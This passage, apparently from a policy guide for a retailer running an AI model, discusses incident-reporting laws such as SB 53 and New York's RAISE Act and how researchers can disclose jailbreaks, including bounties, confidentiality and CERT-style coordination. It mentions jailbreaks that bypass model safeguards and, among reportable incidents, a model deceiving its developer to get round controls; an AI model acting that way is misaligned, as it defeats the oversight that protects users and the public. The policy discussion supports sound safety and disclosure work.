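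- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A jailbreak is not on the list. A provider would have to report one only if it led to a listed incident, such as a mass poisoning with a chemical weapon that a jailbroken model had helped design. The bypass that took Fable 5 offline for 19 days was therefore probably not reportable.

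The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives reporting deadlines of 15 days under SB 53 and 72 hours under the New York law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York law also uses the term "critical safety incident". Legislators revised the law after first passing it, so a provider's lawyers should check the definition in the amended text before concluding that a jailbreak falls outside it.

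OpenAI's internal plan deliberately covers more events than the law requires it to report. Its framework defines the severe risks it plans for as including those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The company doesn't use this definition to decide whether to report a particular event, but the definition gives an idea of how far the retailer's two-week incident is from the disasters these laws address.

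If a jailbreak exposed customers' personal data, data protection law could require the retailer to notify a regulator. The retailer's contract with the provider may also require a report, and the retailer should check the deadline for it before an incident occurs.

### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

Outside researchers often find jailbreaks before a provider does, but they may have trouble telling anyone. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave focused their criticism on confidentiality agreements and on providers that grade reports about their own models.

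Anthropic and OpenAI pay bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks under secrecy rules, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether those rules let researchers warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Researchers outside the bounties have no safe channel for reporting such jailbreaks, and looking for the jailbreaks may break the provider's usage rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also discourages providers from acknowledging reports, because a written record might help to prove negligence. This is plausible, but they offer no case in which a provider ignored a report for that reason.

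Developers have a serious argument for confidentiality, because if a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the provider has fixed it, anyone can use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and want agreements to keep covering the full prompts and harmful answers, but they object to silence that continues after a fix. A provider could reply that even an old technique may hint at new ones, but a general description would reveal much less than the prompt itself.

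Google gives a different reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks: fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies on reporting tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they could flag a bad answer but couldn't describe the method behind it, and they got no acknowledgement. A lasting fix can be slow, as Google says, but rapid response needs only a few examples, so a report can be useful long before that fix is ready.

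The objection to self-grading also applies to Anthropic's draft scale. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, so a provider can end up with a lower severity level by persuading a researcher to stay silent. Secrecy reduces the immediate danger, which is a fair reason for the rule, but someone else could still find the same technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want providers to publish their grading criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Managers could overrule the expert, but they would have to sign off on the decision, and the overrides would appear in public statistics.

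For the longer term, they propose an independent body that would receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company and agree a date for publication. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the centre's process.

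An intermediary can't make a provider respond, though. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a complaint from a researcher who, together with people from CERT, described several ways past Claude's safeguards in July. The researcher says that one jailbreak still works and that Anthropic doesn't answer emails about it. This is one person's account, but the researcher appears to have involved the kind of organisation that Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend.

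A retailer can solve a small part of this problem itself by publishing an address for reports about its assistant, promising not to suspend people who test it in good faith, and passing their findings to the provider. Otherwise, a researcher who tries 15 versions of a prompt to confirm a problem will look much like one of the 34 fraudsters.
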